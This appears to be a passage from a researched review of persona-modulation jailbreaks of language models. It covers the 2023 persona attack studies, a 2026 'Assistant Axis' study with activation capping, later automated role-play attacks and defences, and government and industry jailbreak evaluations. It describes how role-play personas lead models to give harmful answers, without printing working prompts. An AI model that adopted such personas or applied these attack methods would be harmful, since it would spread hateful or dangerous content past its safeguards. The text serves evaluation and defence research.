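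DailyAI, a smaller outlet, had covered the paper in November. Its article, *Study reveals new techniques for jailbreaking language models* (2023), described the 42.48% figure as GPT-4's "rate of answering harmful inputs", but the figure is the rate of harmful answers. The article also quoted Yingzhen Li of Imperial College London, who said that the research "does not create new problems, but it certainly streamlines attacks". That is a fair assessment, given how much earlier work there was on role-play and model-written attacks.

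Arush Tagade, another of the paper's authors, suggested to DailyAI that personas work because training a model to be a good character also teaches it what a bad one is like, which makes the bad one easy to evoke. He added that this was an impression from his experiments and that nobody had established it academically. The published experiment did not test this explanation.

In a post about the paper on the Alignment Forum, a site for research on AI alignment, Shah and colleagues wrote that they wanted to show that leading models "can't be fully aligned to the desires of their creators". The post received one comment, from Roger Dearnaley, who described the result much more modestly. He read it as showing that anyone who tries enough ways of asking what an unreasonable person would say about a bad thing will often get an answer from most models. He noted a few exceptions, including theft and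 cannibalism, which were among the lowest-scoring categories.

Dearnaley's phrase about trying enough ways fits the count of 36 categories out of 43 better than it fits the headline rates, since a category needed only one flagged answer from each model to count. The rest of his reading is harder to dismiss, because the experiment included no plain request to play the same characters.

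## Whether newer models still yield

Three questions about newer models are easily confused: whether the prompts from 2023 still work, whether the method would work if someone ran it again with a current model writing new personas for a current target, and, most broadly, whether role-play of any kind still gets models to misbehave. The answers can differ. A model might refuse every old prompt because its developer trained it on similar ones, yet accept a new persona. It might also play a bigot on request but refuse to help with a weapon, whatever character it is asked to play.

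### The prompts from 2023

Shah and colleagues wrote that they would monitor whether future versions of GPT-4, Claude 2 and Vicuna were vulnerable to the same prompts. They do not appear to have published any results, and their forum post about the paper has no update. Other researchers would have needed the prompts to run the same test, and Shah and colleagues withheld them, though they offered to collaborate with people doing related safety work.

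The closest thing to a retest is the January 2026 study by Lu and colleagues, several of whom work at Anthropic. They took 1,100 pairs, each consisting of a persona instruction and a question, from a dataset covering 44 categories of harm, and gave them to Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, open-weight models from Google, Alibaba and Meta. Depending on the model, between 65.3% and 88.5% of the answers were harmful, compared with between 0.5% and 4.5% when the models received the questions alone.

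Lu and colleagues attribute the dataset to Shah and colleagues but do not explain how they obtained it. Their appendix refers readers to the 2023 paper for details, and the front page of their public code does not mention it. The offer to collaborate makes private sharing plausible.

The dataset also differs from the one in the 2023 paper, which had 43 categories. The extra category may be "spreading hate speech", which is among Lu and colleagues' examples but not on the 2023 list. Lu and colleagues used 440 questions in one experiment, or about ten per category, while the 2023 experiment used one per category. The dataset may therefore extend the original, and some persona instructions may be new. If so, the results are partly evidence about the method rather than the old prompts.

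With more questions, the average depends less on how any one question was worded, but some of the questions are still innocuous. Some of the 440 are explicitly harmful, including one about carrying out a ransomware attack, but others are harmless until a persona gives them a harmful meaning. For example, one question is about reducing overhead costs, and its persona is a business owner who evades tax. Any model can answer that question with ordinary business advice, so the low baseline is again poor evidence that the models were refusing.

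Wording may also explain some of the oddest results from 2023, such as the zero rate for cannibalism. In an example from Lu and colleagues, Gemma 2 plays a cannibal and discusses the subject enthusiastically. The model and the question differ from those used in 2023, but the example suggests that the zero did not reflect a general refusal to discuss cannibalism.

Lu and colleagues used the language model DeepSeek-V3 as the judge. Unlike the 2023 judge, it was given the question as well as the answer, and it was told to grade how much usable information the answer contained. Its judgments matched a human's on 91.6% of 200 samples. Even if every disagreement was a harmless answer judged harmful, and the sample was typical of the whole, the lowest of the three rates would still be about 57%, so the judge's mistakes alone don't explain the high rates. It is less clear what the rates measure,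 because Lu and colleagues do not specify which grades they counted as harmful. Several of the in-character answers they print are bigoted opinions with little practical use.

These rates are higher than the 36% to 61% that Shah and colleagues reported, but they don't show that models became more vulnerable after 2023, because the models, questions and judge all changed. They show only that three models released after the 2023 paper still readily took on harmful characters. None of the three is a leading model of late 2026, and Lu and colleagues switched off Qwen's reasoning mode, in which it works through a problem before answering.

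### The Assistant Axis

The jailbreak test was part of a larger study of how models represent the character they are playing. Lu and colleagues had each model play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and answer the same 240 questions in each. They recorded the model's activations during the answers and averaged them for each role. They then did the same for the model's default character, the helpful assistant that its developer had trained it to be. The difference is what they call the Assistant Axis:

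Assistant Axis = average activations as the default assistant − average activations across the other roles

A model's activations at any moment correspond to a point in a space with many dimensions. The Assistant Axis is a direction in that space, and the model's position along it indicates how much it is behaving like its default assistant. Lu and colleagues also looked for the direction along which the roles varied most, without specifying which role was the assistant. In all three models, that direction was close to the Assistant Axis. Evaluators and consultants were near the assistant's end, while ghosts and bards were at the other.

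The main directions were nearly identical in a version of Gemma 2 that had no assistant training. This complicates Arush Tagade's suggestion that a model learns about bad characters by being trained to be a good one. The result suggests that a model can already learn to represent many characters from its pretraining text, before that training begins.

Lu and colleagues changed the activations directly to test whether the axis affects behaviour. When they pushed the models towards the assistant's end during the persona jailbreaks, harmful answers became much less common. The models usually still engaged with the question but gave a harmless answer, and refusals rose only slightly. Pushing the other way made harmful answers slightly more common.

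In another experiment, Lu and colleagues first asked a model to play a role and answer an unrelated question, then asked it something harmful. The further its first reply was from the assistant, the more often its second was harmful, but the correlation was only moderate (0.39 to 0.52). When the first reply was close to the assistant, the second was very rarely harmful. Distance from the assistant is not the same as malice, since the angel and demon roles were about equally far from it, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

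One case study by Lu and colleagues is relevant to how long a persona lasts, and therefore to the advantage that Shah and colleagues saw in longer conversations. Qwen 3 32B was told to play a broker of inside information, and at first it consistently gave unethical advice. The user then asked several practical questions of the kind assistants usually answer, and the model's activations moved back towards the assistant's normal range. When the user next asked for help with something illegal, Qwen refused in half of the repeated runs. This is a single conversation with one model, but it suggests that a persona can wear off without anyone trying to remove it.

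### Activation capping

Constantly pushing a model towards the assistant could damage its other abilities. Lu and colleagues therefore developed activation capping, which intervenes only when the model strays too far. At each of several layers, the successive stages of the model's computation, they apply this rule:

new h = h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here h is the model's activations at that layer and v is the Assistant Axis. The product h·v is the model's position along the axis, and τ is the lowest position allowed, so the "cap" is really a floor on how assistant-like the activations can be. Suppose v has a length of 1 and τ is 5. If the position is 7, the minimum of 2 and 0 is 0, so nothing changes. If the position is 2, the minimum is −3, and the rule adds three units of v to raise the position to 5.

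Lu and colleagues set the capping threshold τ close to the default assistant's average position. They got the best results from capping 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80, all middle or later layers. They report no capping results for Gemma.

According to their paper, capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering performance on four tests of ability, which covered following instructions, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Other accounts of the same work give a smaller reduction. In a summary for general readers, Anthropic puts it at roughly 50%. *Assistants That Assist Consistently*, an article on the website of the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives the rates before and after:

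| Model | Harmful answers without capping | Harmful answers with capping |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 32B | 83% | 41% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65% | 33% |

Both reductions are close to half. Scores on the ability tests stayed about the same or rose slightly. Qwen's mathematics score, for example, went from 81% to 83%.

Even the smaller reduction is large for a change that requires no retraining, but a third or more of the persona jailbreaks still produced harmful answers. The figures may also slightly overstate the method's effect, because Lu and colleagues chose the layers and the threshold by comparing results on these same tests. They did not test capping against prompts written to defeat it. A defence that stops the attack its developers had in mind can fail against an adaptive one, as happened with the R2D2 model.

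### The same method, run afresh

Nobody appears to have repeated the 2023 procedure with a current assistant model and a current target. Shah and colleagues suggested that better assistants might make the attack stronger, but better safety training could weaken it. The procedure began with a prompt that got GPT-4 to cooperate as the assistant, so a newer model could stop it by refusing either to write the personas or to adopt them. Using an open-weight assistant with weaker safeguards would avoid only the first kind of refusal.

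Later researchers have automated role-play attacks in other ways, so their results are an imperfect guide to whether newer models still yield to persona modulation. Zhang and colleagues' search for personas used refusals as feedback. *Jailbreak Mimicry* (2025) describes an attacker model that turns harmful requests into stories. Its dataset began with examples that people wrote by hand and checked against the main target, GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Because both attacks drew on information about how a target responded, their success would not show that GPT-4's original approach, writing personas without seeing any replies, still works.

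The defence has also become more specific. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Intent from Role*, combined a search for stronger persona attacks with training that teaches a model to treat a harmful request the same way whatever character it is playing. On two small open-weight models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, their search found stronger attacks than a standard genetic search, which repeatedly varies prompts and keeps the most successful. The training substantially reduced the success of personas unlike those the models had trained on and largely preserved the models' ability to role-play harmlessly.

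A developer could block persona attacks by making a model refuse to play characters, but that would make it less useful for fiction and games. Li and colleagues' work suggests that small models, at least, can be trained to be more resistant to these attacks while still playing characters. It doesn't show whether any leading developer uses such training.

### Role-play and the leading closed models

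Most of the recent public testing of leading closed models, whose weights are not public, concerns a more demanding kind of attack. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) describes how his team at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, looks for universal jailbreaks. These reliably get a model to give accurate help throughout a harmful process that takes many exchanges. He contrasts them with jailbreaks that get a model to say something toxic once. Much of what Shah and colleagues counted in 2023 was closer to a single toxic remark.

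By December 2025, the AI Security Institute had found a way past the safeguards of every system it had tested. Getting help with biological misuse took about five hours, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content, and open-weight models were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. According to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the expert effort needed for certain kinds of malicious request rose about 40-fold, from ten minutes to seven hours, between two models released six months apart.

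Newer or more capable models are not automatically safer. Davies found that scores on capability tests explained only about 10% of the variation in jailbreak resistance. He attributes improvements in resistance to the engineering effort companies put into safeguards.

An important part of that effort is the safety classifier, a separate model that checks what the user sends or what the main model writes and can block it. Because the main model is also trained to refuse, an attacker has to get past both protections. A persona may change how the main model answers, but the classifier doesn't adopt the persona, and dangerous instructions remain recognisable when a fictional expert delivers them. Shah and colleagues deliberately left the optional moderation tools off in 2023, so their rates are weak evidence of how a system with strong classifiers would perform.

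In July 2026, the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI compared four leading models under identical conditions. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The researchers broke xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, but every attack they ran on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed, and they found no universal jailbreak for either below an estimated $14,000. The estimated costs differed more than a hundredfold across the four models, so whether newer models still yield depends on the model.

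Claims to have jailbroken the stronger systems can be hard to settle. Shortly after Fable 5 became generally available in June 2026, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken it with a prompt. Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. Like the disagreement over the 2023 rates, this one is about what a model has to do before an attack counts as successful.

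Anthropic reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for the later Fable 5.1. Because the model is better at hacking, the company gave its cyber classifiers a wider safety margin. It acknowledges that they block some harmless or borderline requests, though less often than Fable 5's classifiers did at launch.

Classifiers can also fail against a capable attacker. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Its success is not evidence that an ordinary persona prompt would work.

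None of these evaluators appears to have run the prompts from 2023, and their headline results do not separate role-play from other attacks. They also concentrate on weapons and hacking, where the potential damage is greatest and developers' safeguards are strongest. In 2023, personas worked best on subjects such as xenophobia, sexism and disinformation. A classifier that detects help with biological weapons is not designed to block a sexist monologue. The best public clue about such material is Davies's figure of ten minutes for harmful content outside biology, but it covers attacks of every kind by expert testers.
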